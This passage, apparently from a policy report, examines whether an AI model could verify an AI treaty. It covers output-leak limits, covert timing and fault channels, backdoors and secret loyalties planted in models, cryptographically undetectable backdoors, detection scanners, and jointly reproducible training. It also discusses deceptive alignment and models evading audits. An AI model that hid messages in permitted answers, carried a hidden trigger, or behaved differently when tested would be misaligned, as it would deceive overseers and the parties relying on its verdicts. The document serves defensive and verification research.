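A model can also behave differently under test without either state intending it. Training rewards good verdicts on practice files, and if those files differ consistently from real ones, the model can learn to treat the two differently. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want during training and testing but pursues other aims elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against this. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained models to behave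 deceptively. That experiment is evidence that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but it does not show how often it arises by itself.

Realistic tests are hard to arrange under a treaty. The host will not want to hand over its secret training logs for practice, so the states would probably have to test the verifier on invented files or on old ones that no longer matter. A capable model might recognise from such files that it was being tested, which a plutonium counter cannot do unless somebody builds in a way to detect tests.

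### What a smaller or rule-based verifier would lose

Using a smaller model would not solve the problem. Cutting it from eight billion weights to one billion would probably make it worse at reading code and logs, and nobody could fully understand the smaller model either. On ARC's evidence, full understanding fails somewhere between 32 and 432 weights, and a network needs far more weights than that to make sense of a training log.

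Written rules are more promising, at least for tasks that people can define exactly. ARC's researchers built their own network for the same task as the 432-weight one. It needed 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, but they knew what it computed, and it was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained network. To verify a treaty, ordinary programs could compare hashes, check a model against an approved list and confirm that a second run gave the same output.

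Rules would be much worse than a language model at judging what a model is for, what kind of data went into it, or whether its reasoning is readable. Cankaya warns that keyword matching and simple pattern recognition can fail on material they were not designed for, especially when someone tries to evade them. A rule that searches for a forbidden function by name will miss it once a programmer renames it, but a language model can often tell what the function does. Cankaya gives no figures for how much accuracy a treaty checker would lose by relying on rules.

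The two states could recover some of that ability by having a large model write the rules before the inspection. Vibecheck, a program its developers created with Anthropic's Claude in two months, came second in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. Both states could read a program like that line by line, whichever model had drafted it. They could also keep the old records and check them again with later versions, so the host would have to guess what future rules might catch. But no version could test whether a model's reasoning was readable until somebody had defined "readable" in terms a program can measure.

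## Limiting what an inspector-built verifier can leak

A host can limit how much an inspector-built verifier leaks, even if the host cannot understand the verifier. The verifier runs on a sealed computer, so the inspector learns only what leaves that computer. If only short verdicts can leave, the host can calculate the largest possible leak by counting verdicts, without examining the verifier's weights.

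### Counting the possible messages

Suppose that the verifier gives K verdicts and that each is one of A permitted answers. There are A^K possible sequences of answers, so the inspector can learn at most

K × log₂(A) bits.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely and less otherwise, so a thousand verdicts can carry at most 1,000 bits. This limit applies even if an intelligence service trained the verifier to steal secrets, because it depends only on how many different messages the verifier can send. The host has to trust a filter that blocks everything except the permitted answers and a counter that cuts off output after K answers. Both can be short conventional programs or simple circuits, which the host can check much as it would check a warhead instrument.

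An honest verifier would come nowhere near the limit. If one file in 1,000 breaks the rules, each verdict carries on average

−0.001 × log₂(0.001) − 0.999 × log₂(0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits,

or about 11 bits for the thousand. The remaining 989 bits are spare capacity that a dishonest verifier could use to send something else.

The verifier could not use all of that capacity unnoticed. To send 1,000 bits, it would have to answer "not compliant" about half the time, and a host that had kept the treaty would know that those answers were false. The host could insist on stopping after a handful of accusations. If the rules allow at most five in 1,000 verdicts, there are about 8.3 trillion possible sequences, and the limit falls to 43 bits. Five accusations can carry that much because the position of each one carries information. A single false accusation at a chosen place among 1,000 verdicts can carry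 nearly 10 bits.

The harm 43 bits could do depends on the secret. The eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up 128 billion bits, so stealing them at this rate would take nearly three billion rounds of 1,000 verdicts. But a password is far smaller, and some valuable secrets fit into one bit, such as whether the host used a particular method to train its latest model. Cankaya warns that even fewer than ten leaked bits could matter, because the inspector's devices would work directly on weights, training data and customer data.

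### Forty questions, eighty bits

*Agentic Witnessing*, by Rowstron (2026) of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a system built around a limit of this kind. Its main example is scientific publishing, where a reviewer wants to know whether private code does what a paper claims, but the code's owner does not want to show it.

The system uses three software agents. The auditor, a language model with supporting software, acts as the verifier. It runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a chip that can attest which program it is running. The host's agent keeps the files on the host's own hardware and lets the auditor list, read and search them. The inspector's agent, also based on a language model, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and chooses each based on earlier answers. The auditor searches the files and answers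 each question with True, False, Unsure or Error, without giving a reason.

A fixed filter blocks any reply that isn't one of the four allowed answers. But an inspector with unlimited questions could still learn a secret key by asking about one bit at a time. The host therefore limits the number of questions, typically to 40 per session. Each answer is one of four possibilities and so carries at most two bits, which means 40 answers can reveal at most 80 bits.

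The host's agent also hashes every file before the questions begin. The agent and the auditor then add each request and reply to a running hash that both sign, so the host cannot swap a file during the questioning. Rowstron checked this protocol with two formal verification tools, and one of them, Tamarin, found no sequence of messages that would let an attacker obtain the files. These checks do not cover what an inspector can work out from the answers.

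According to Rowstron, the 80-bit limit makes it infeasible to reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key. That is right for a single session, which would leave 176 bits of the key unknown, but three sessions could reveal 240 bits and leave only 65,536 possible keys, which a computer could try in moments. The limit must therefore cover all sessions combined. The host can also keep keys out of the files and change them often, so that leaked bits lose their value, but it cannot do this with its weights or training methods.

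The 80 bits don't seem to include the log that the auditor sends when a session ends. This log records the auditor's full reasoning, and both sides get a copy, encrypted so that only the host can read it. A dishonest auditor might hide information in the log's length or in the encrypted text. A treaty system could avoid this by sending the log only to the host.

### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tried the system on 21 published codebases that accompany computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The inspector's agent had to settle five questions about each codebase:

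- Does it implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from it?
- Is it complete, and has someone tested it?
- Is it of production quality or prototype quality?
- Is its cryptography correct?

Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so a limit of 40 per audit would have cut a third of them short. At two bits each, 54 questions could carry 108 bits.

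The expected answer to the first two questions was yes, because the code was supposed to belong to the paper. The system answered yes in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron checked the other five answers and thought they seemed correct. One repository, for the StreamBox system, lacked the main components that its paper describes.

As a negative control, Rowstron then gave the inspector's agent a wrong paper, chosen at random from the same set. All 42 answers to the first two questions were correctly no. This test was easy because the wrong paper described entirely different software, whereas a cheating host's files would match its declarations in almost every respect. The system also passed one harder test. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of queries before the code contained them, and the audit found that they were missing.

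The other three questions concern only the code, so changing the paper should not have changed the answers. Rowstron counts 18 changed answers and describes them as less than 20 per cent of the total, but that total includes the first two questions. Only 63 answers should have stayed the same, and 18 is 29 per cent of those. Rowstron suggests that the changed answers were borderline cases. Deciding whether a model's reasoning is readable would probably produce many borderline cases too.

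Rowstron checked the system's answers by giving Gemini CLI, a coding tool, full access to the code, the papers and the system's verdicts. Nobody checked every answer by hand. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, none of them on the first two questions. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both systems used the same Gemini model and could make the same mistakes. In one disagreement that would worry an inspector, the system had judged StreamBox's code complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons.

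The experiment did not test the system's privacy under realistic conditions. Rowstron's processor had no suitable TEE, so the software imitated one. The auditor also sent the material it read to an outside model, and the 80-bit limit does not apply to what that model's provider receives. The host can choose the provider and rely on a confidentiality agreement. That may satisfy a company, but it is unlikely to satisfy a Chinese ministry if its training code would go to Google. Rowstron also suggests running a smaller model, such as one with eight billion weights, entirely inside the TEE, so that nothing goes to an outside provider. He expects this version to give worse answers and did not test it.

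Cankaya thinks the software could be used in a treaty system but objects to its dependence on TEEs. Rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial chip maker to keep out either its own government or foreign ones.

### Letting the model answer in sentences

Allowing only four possible answers is very restrictive. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a version of the environment that Shumailov and colleagues had proposed, and let the model reply in free text. For example, one party supplies a document, and another asks questions about it but is not allowed to learn certain names or dates.

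Counting the possible messages gives little reassurance, because a single reply of 48 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle carry nearly 800 bits. Duddu and He instead train the model to resist questions designed to extract protected details, and use a second language model to check each reply and rewrite it if it seems to reveal any.

They tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, both with working TEEs. Without the defences, hostile questions extracted protected details in 49 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. With both defences, they succeeded in at most 4 per cent of cases, and indirect requests, such as asking the model to describe a protected name or spell it out, succeeded in at most 5 per cent.

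A rate of 4 per cent would still mean about 40 leaks from 1,000 hostile questions. The true rate could be higher, because the test counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, a limitation Duddu and He acknowledge. Qwen3-8B was also both the monitor and the judge of indirect leaks, so the judge may have missed some of the same leaks as the monitor.

For a treaty, the larger problem is that Duddu and He tested hostile questions put to an honest model, while a model built by the inspector may not be honest. Such a model could encode a secret in its choice of harmless synonyms, and a monitor would have no obvious reason to rewrite the result. A host that distrusts the model itself is safer with a filter that allows only four words than with one designed to detect suspicious sentences.

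### Channels that the count can miss

Even with a short list of answers, the verifier can use a permitted answer to report something else. For example, it could return "not compliant" whenever the host's code contains a technique that interests the inspector. Rowstron suggests that the host could approve each question in advance. This would stop an inspector from openly asking about keys, but not from building a model that answers a different question from the approved one. Such leaks stay within the limit of K × log₂(A), and they are easier to notice when the only question is whether the host complied, because an innocent host knows what the answer should be. They are harder to notice in Rowstron's system, where True and False are both routine answers.

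The timing of a verdict can also carry a message. If the inspector can distinguish 1,024 different delays, each delay can carry 10 bits, five times as much as a choice among four words. Rowstron proposes releasing every answer after a constant time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes per answer, a session of 40 questions would take more than 13 hours. Duddu and He address part of the problem by making the model generate a fixed number of tokens for every reply, so that the response time does not reveal the reply's length. This works if the software that runs the model can be trusted.

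The inspector could also build the verifier to fail deliberately. If it produces a result that the surrounding equipment refuses to release, the inspector notices the silence, and Cankaya calculates that each deliberate fault can leak one bit. The host can allow for this by counting silence as another answer, in which case a thousand yes-or-no verdicts can carry about 1,585 bits instead of 1,000. Cankaya wants the two states to agree on a rate above which faults become suspicious. But verifiers also fail by accident, and Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

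A false accusation can do more harm than leaking the few bits it carries, because it can lead to a closer inspection, as with Scher and Thiergart's classifier. The host therefore needs a separate limit on what the inspector can examine after an accusation. Cankaya suggests that in a dispute the auditing environment could release only the hashes of the suspicious data. Even this reveals a little, since picking one hash from 1,000 can convey about 10 bits.

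### How the host can watch the exit

Cankaya considers an inspector's device unacceptable to the host if it handles secret data and the host cannot confirm exactly what enters and leaves it. The proposed checks rely mainly on optical fibre.

The inspector's requests enter the auditing environment through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The host also taps the light on both sides of the link, so it would notice any signal travelling backwards.

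A splitter gives the host an exact copy of everything the inspector's device sends. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The host recomputes the output and compares it with the copy. This is straightforward for hashes, which have only one correct value. For verdicts, Cankaya would compare the outputs of several machines before releasing anything.

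A copy of the data might not reveal a message hidden in the light itself, for instance in slight changes of wavelength. The host's equipment therefore converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and then back into light, which preserves only the data. The equipment can also send verdicts in batches or at random times to remove any message hidden in their timing. Because the host could alter a verdict as it passes through this equipment, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the inspector's device, which checks that nothing has changed.

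These checks cover only the agreed exits, so the host still has to guard the rest of the environment against leaks through radio signals, sound and the power supply. Cankaya has not settled how to power the equipment securely. The environment may be as small as three server racks, which makes strict guarding more practical than for a whole data centre, but every additional site is another place where secrets could leak.

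The verifier could also leak secrets left in its memory after use. Shumailov and colleagues noted in 2025 that the TEEs on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to ensure that nothing remained, so operators would have to power-cycle them. The host would be safer keeping the hardware permanently, as it would keep an instrument that had measured a warhead.

### Why this does not reassure the inspector

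Narrow outputs make certification much easier, but they don't help with authentication. A backdoor, or instructions hidden in the host's files, could make the verifier clear a violation, and the false "compliant" would still be a permitted answer. It would pass the filter, use no more of the budget than a true one and arrive on time. The host's equipment would forward it unaltered, and the returned copy would match.

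The restrictions also remove evidence that might have exposed the error. In Rowstron's system, the inspector never receives the auditor's reasons, and only the host can decrypt the log that contains them. An inspector told only that StreamBox's code was complete would not have known that the files were empty.

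## Hidden backdoors planted by the host or the inspector

If a host built a verifier that answered "compliant" to everything, the inspector would expose the deception by testing it on a few files that plainly break the rules. A backdoored verifier would pass that test, because only the state that planted the backdoor knows the trigger that activates it, which might be a certain string of characters in a comment.

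The host could use a backdoor more easily than the inspector could, because the host writes the files that the verifier reads. It can put the trigger in the logs of a forbidden training run and leave it out of everything else. The inspector writes none of those files, so its trigger has to be something it expects to find there, such as the name of a project its spies have heard about, or something it can add to its own request. Either kind of trigger would make the verifier return "not compliant".

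### Loyalty without a fixed trigger

A capable model could also favour one state without a chosen signal, by judging for itself when to do so. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Researchers call that actor the principal. A verifier loyal to China might identify logs as coming from a Chinese laboratory and interpret any ambiguous evidence in the laboratory's favour. This bias would look much like honest error to an inspector.

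Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind. They trained versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts when a user's views suggested that those acts would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met these conditions, and did so for other politicians in at most 1 per cent of conversations.

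Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five methods that only send prompts and read replies, such as asking the model outright or writing the start of its answer. They collected 30 replies for each method and model. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing, even if they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When they knew the name, no method worked in more than 17 per cent of replies from any model. These audits produced no false alarms on the untrained models. An automated auditor that knew both the name and the conditions drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the trained models, but it also drew similar replies from the smallest untrained model in 70 per cent of conversations.

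An inspector would be in a better position than most of those auditors, because it would suspect the host from the start. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that an AI's loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders something to look for. Testers could present the same violation as American, then Chinese, then French, and compare the verdicts. This test would miss a loyalty that depends on something subtler than a name, such as a laboratory's programming style.

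A loyalty that works 70 per cent of the time would also serve a cheating host poorly, because the verifier would still report about three in ten of its violations. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

### What three thousand tests can show

Suppose that a verifier gives the wrong verdict on a fraction p of the files it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n random tests in a row is

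(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this comes to about 0.05, so 3,000 correct verdicts give 95 per cent confidence that the ordinary error rate is at most 0.1 per cent. This result is useful if nobody has planted a backdoor. Cankaya gives the same figure for random checks of a host's records.

It reveals almost nothing about a trigger. A random 40-bit trigger could be a string of eight characters, each from an alphabet of 32. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, or about 1.1 trillion. If each test file contains one random string, the chance that 3,000 tests include the trigger is

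3,000 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000000027,

or about three in a billion.

More computing power helps the testers only until the attacker lengthens the trigger. They would need about 760 billion tests for an even chance of finding the 40-bit string. Cankaya's example of a large fleet, with 200,000 chips, handles about 17 billion requests a day, so it could run that many short tests in about 45 days, or faster if each file held thousands of strings. But if the attacker used sixteen characters instead of eight, the same fleet would need about 135 billion years at one string per test.

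The calculation assumes that only the exact string sets off the backdoor, but real backdoors are often less precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor into the 7-billion-weight Qwen model for comparison. After 896 training examples, the backdoor fired every time the trigger appeared, but soon afterwards it also fired on up to 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger. After 16,000 examples, that rate had fallen to 1 per cent.

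If a backdoor accidentally activated on 1 per cent of known violations, the verifier would wrongly clear about 30 in 3,000 tests. The inspector would notice these errors but might mistake them for ordinary ones. A patient attacker can also make accidental activations rarer, for instance by requiring several separate signals at once, which sharply reduces them according to *Lethe* (2025).

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

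Mathematical work suggests that better testing may never solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. They proved one result for a customer who can only query the classifier and another for a customer who can also read its weights.

The result for black-box access uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The dishonest company takes any classifier and adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component outputs whatever the company wants. Otherwise, the original classifier produces the output.

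The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient observer without the secret key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones, because each message needs its own signature. In a treaty, the host could sign each forbidden log separately, so catching one would not help the inspector find others.

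This result covers any classifier, so it applies to a language model that answers "compliant" or "not compliant". But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who can read the weights. They think this might be possible but do not prove it.

Their result for white-box access is more surprising but much narrower. It concerns a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

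h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random, then trains only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. These numbers have a hidden regularity, so that adding a secret list k to any input shifts every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about a half, ignoring whole numbers. Because a shift of half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

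To distinguish the rigged numbers from genuine ones, an observer would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable even for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers together. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor uses the same k for every input, so anyone who obtains one input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and use the difference to trigger the backdoor on any input.

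Two states building a verifier can't rule out a backdoor just by agreeing on the data and the training program if one side alone supplies the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties could generate these numbers together, using a protocol that works as long as at least one party is honest.

### Why large language models remain an open case

The white-box proof needs a first layer whose weights stay exactly as the trainer drew them, but training a large language model changes the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. So nobody has proved whether a state could hide a backdoor in a language model from a rival that holds the weights.

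Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives defenders some reassurance about backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples. If an attacker can train a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, then a learning procedure can work out the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot plant it through labels either.

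Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models recognised the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret multiplier, and whether the list was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Both sides scored about 50 per cent on this rule, no better than guessing.

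These results depend on the defender having examples of the trigger, and finding even one is the three-in-a-billion problem. Kaneko also tried Piccolo, an existing method that searches for strings that make a model produce a known output. Given access to the backdoored model, Piccolo found good enough examples for rules that required up to eight separate strings, but it usually failed when a rule required ten. A treaty inspector would know which output to search for, because a cheating host wants known violations to come back as "compliant".

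Kaneko's result does not constrain a state that builds the verifier alone. Such a state can edit the weights directly or control the random numbers. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. They claim that an observer who holds the weights cannot activate the backdoor. That would defeat a search for the trigger, even if the observer could tell that something had been planted.

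### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, looked for a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on some inputs an attacker chose. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Each request includes a random number, and the program never receives x and y together. The user repeats this several times with new values of u and takes the most common answer.

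The same approach can provably remove even undetectable backdoors from some models, without access to their weights. It also assumes that the attacker chooses the input, as a host does when it writes its own logs. But it works only if the true answers lie close to a simple function, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and verdicts on whether a training run broke a treaty do not. Nobody knows how to split a training log into random logs whose verdicts combine into a verdict on the original. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence for real systems.

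The 2022 paper sets out the limits of two more familiar remedies. The inspector might train the finished model a little further to try to damage the backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the standard method does not change it. The inspector might instead add random noise to each input and average the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger to withstand it.

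The nearest equivalent to adding noise to code and logs is rewriting them. Before the verifier reads a file, a short program that both sides have checked could strip the comments and rename every variable. This would destroy a trigger hidden in a comment but not one hidden in the order of the calculations, and it might remove evidence that the verifier needs.

### What detection experiments have found

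The best-known experiment on hidden triggers in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to be helpful during testing but turn harmful in response to cues such as the current year in the prompt, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts. According to Lamerton and Roger, safety training failed to remove the backdoors and could even hide them when it used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A backdoor in a treaty verifier could also use a date as its trigger, because every training log contains dates. But testers who thought of this could try every day of the next eight years in about 3,000 tests.

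Later work has been more encouraging for defenders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner tries to make a model repeat training examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models.

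Those figures are good but come from tests on only a few models. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still clear 13 clean models in a row about one time in twenty. The scanner is also weaker against triggers that vary or depend on context, and against models trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, all of which a state intelligence service would presumably use.

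The same review describes probes, simple formulas that researchers apply to a model's internal activity. In over 99% of comparisons on sleeper agents, probes gave a higher score to a model about to misbehave than to one behaving normally. Some probes worked without any example of the trigger. A probe could run alongside the verifier during a real inspection, when the trigger would be in the files. Lamerton and Roger caution that nobody has shown whether probes also work on models trained to resist detection.

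Other methods may get close to a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a sleeper agent based on Llama-2-7B, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. This backdoor evidently required a closer match to its trigger than those in the pruning study, where substitute words worked. An inspector who got such a list from testing a verifier would have good reason to be suspicious but could not demonstrate a false verdict.

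Some experiments begin with the trigger already known, which makes them less relevant to an inspector. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so removing them might leave the backdoor working. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model with 8 billion weights and 40 responses, half of them triggered. Even a perfect score on the 20 clean responses would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent.

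According to the threat analysis, training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts made backdoors easier to remove when the trigger was unknown. The analysis treats this training as a way to reduce risk from defined kinds of attack.

None of these studies tested a model built to check a treaty. The closest case is a safety classifier, which also reads text and returns a short judgement. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Bowers and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor in such a classifier. The classifier lost so little robustness that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, could miss the backdoor.

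### Could repeated probing deter an attacker?

Perhaps an inspector does not need to find every backdoor, only enough of them to make planting one a bad bet. Cankaya raises this as an open question, asking whether "probabilistic deterrence" could work against backdoors until the states have a reliable way to verify training. The reasoning comes from work by Aumann and Lindell on adversaries who cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back when

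q × C > G,

where q is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating.

This works well for checking a host's records, because a host that cheats often gives the inspector many chances to catch it. It works badly for a random trigger, because if q is three in a billion, the penalty for getting caught would have to be hundreds of millions of times the gain. Attackers can also test their methods in secret on copies of the system, as Cankaya notes, and a host that built the verifier has a perfect copy.

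Scanning the weights gives better odds. If a scanner caught a host's backdoor as often as Microsoft's scanner caught the backdoors in its test, q would be 0.88, and the host's loss from getting caught would only have to be slightly larger than its gain. But the host could run any published scanner itself and keep only a backdoor that it missed. The inspector would need methods the host had not seen, or would have to keep the weights and scan them again years later, as it could with old records.

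The inspector could also test the verifier on the host's real files, which must contain the trigger if the host is using one. The verifier would read each file many times inside the barrier, with different lines reworded or removed each time, and the system would count how often the verdict changed. If each alteration had a one in ten chance of breaking the trigger, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 30 independent alterations would break it. The host would then risk being caught every time it used the backdoor, as it does when it falsifies a record.

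This method would have trouble with borderline files, whose verdicts might change for innocent reasons, as some answers did in Rowstron's test on 21 codebases. The states would have to measure how often that happens on files known to be clean before they could treat a changed verdict as evidence. The method would also miss a trigger designed to survive alterations or a loyalty that depends on the whole file.

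Even a confirmed backdoor might not show who planted it. If the host built the verifier alone, the host is almost certainly responsible. If the two states built it together, a trigger that makes the verifier overlook violations would seem to point to the host, but an inspector looking for a reason to leave the treaty could have planted it instead.

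## Building the verifier jointly so that both sides can reproduce it

Two states can each make the same verifier at home. They agree on a training recipe, follow it on their own computers, and compare the resulting weights. If the weights match bit for bit, each state has a verifier that it trained itself and that is identical to its rival's. Both states can then accept the verifier under Cankaya's rule that a state should trust only software it made at home or can verify formally.

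Each state can rerun all of the verifier's training without entering the other's buildings, because the training recipe contains only material that the two states have chosen to share. Repeating the training of the host's own models is much harder, because it requires the host's private data and code. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of such work in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

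### The steps of a joint build

No complete procedure for two rival states seems to exist yet, but published systems supply most of the parts. A build could go like this:

1. **Task and tests.** The states write down the questions the verifier must answer, the permitted verdicts and the error rates they will accept. Each prepares test files and gives the other only their hashes, so that neither can tailor the training data to the other's tests.
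2. **Data.** They assemble the training files, including examples of compliant and non-compliant records with agreed verdicts. Either state can veto a file, as either could veto a part in a jointly designed warhead instrument.
3. **Code and settings.** They fix the training program, the size of the network, the number format and the rules for rounding and adding.
4. **Commitment.** They hash every file and sign the list of hashes.
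5. **Seed.** They draw the random seed together and add it to the signed record.
6. **Training.** One state, or both in a shared building, trains the verifier and records a hash of the weights at regular intervals.
7. **Retraining.** Each state repeats the whole run on its own machines. If both do this at the same time, they can skip the shared run.
8. **Comparison.** They compare the final hashes, then reveal the test files and try the verifier on them.

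The seed needs particular care because it determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training files. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training steps outsiders can repeat exactly. Every random choice in the run follows from one seed, 42, which the developers chose. A state that chose the seed alone could train many versions of the verifier and keep the one whose errors suited it best. Control of the random numbers also made Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor possible.

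To share control, each state secretly draws a random number of 256 bits, A or B, and gives the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers and compute

S = A ⊕ B,

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. If either number is truly random, so is S, whatever the other state did. The hashes stop a state from choosing its number after seeing its rival's.

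The state that reveals its number last will learn S before the other does, and could fake an equipment failure if it disliked the result. But nobody can tell how a seed will affect the finished verifier without training it, which takes days or weeks. If the state had only one minute to reveal its number, it would have almost no basis for deciding whether to fake a failure.

The two sides have to draw the random seed after they commit to the data. A state that knew the seed while it could still propose data could run repeated trials to find innocent-looking files that biased the verifier in its favour.

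### What matching weights prove

If the hashes match, each state knows that the weights came from the agreed data, code, settings and seed, and that nobody added training files in secret or edited the weights afterwards. Each state can confirm this using only its own machines and staff. A match closes the gap that Kaneko's result left for a state that builds a verifier alone.

A match does not show that the verifier judges well, because both copies will make the same mistakes. If both states accepted a poisoned training file, both copies will have learned from it. Donaghy and colleagues claim that an exact replay lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. This seems too strong, because an auditor can know every file that went into a network without knowing what the network learned from them.

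Checking only part of a training run gives much weaker assurance. Suppose that a state divides its run into 1,000 segments and tampers with 10 of them. If its rival reruns 100 segments at random, the chance of missing all 10 is about

(1 − 100/1,000)¹⁰ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so the rival catches at least one about 65 per cent of the time. If the cheat has altered only one segment, the chance of catching it falls to 10 per cent. One segment may well be enough, because Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points can plant a backdoor. Rerunning the whole training would catch the change every time.

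Spot checks also have to detect forged records. In an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, and the checker reruns the intervals in which the weights changed most. The checker has to tolerate small differences, because the same training gives slightly different weights on different chips, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde* that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such schemes.

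*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that uses a model's saved weights to check its claimed training history. A model's memorization of a file tends to be strongest just after it trains on that file, so the checker tests whether memorization of each segment of the training data peaks at the next saved copy of the weights. This pattern appeared in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger Pythia model. The test can expose an invented training history, but it relies on averages over many files, so a few extra files could go undetected.

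*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open research challenge, but two states that can rerun everything do not have to solve it.

### Why the same recipe can give different weights

Ordinary training software would fail the comparison even if both states were honest, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

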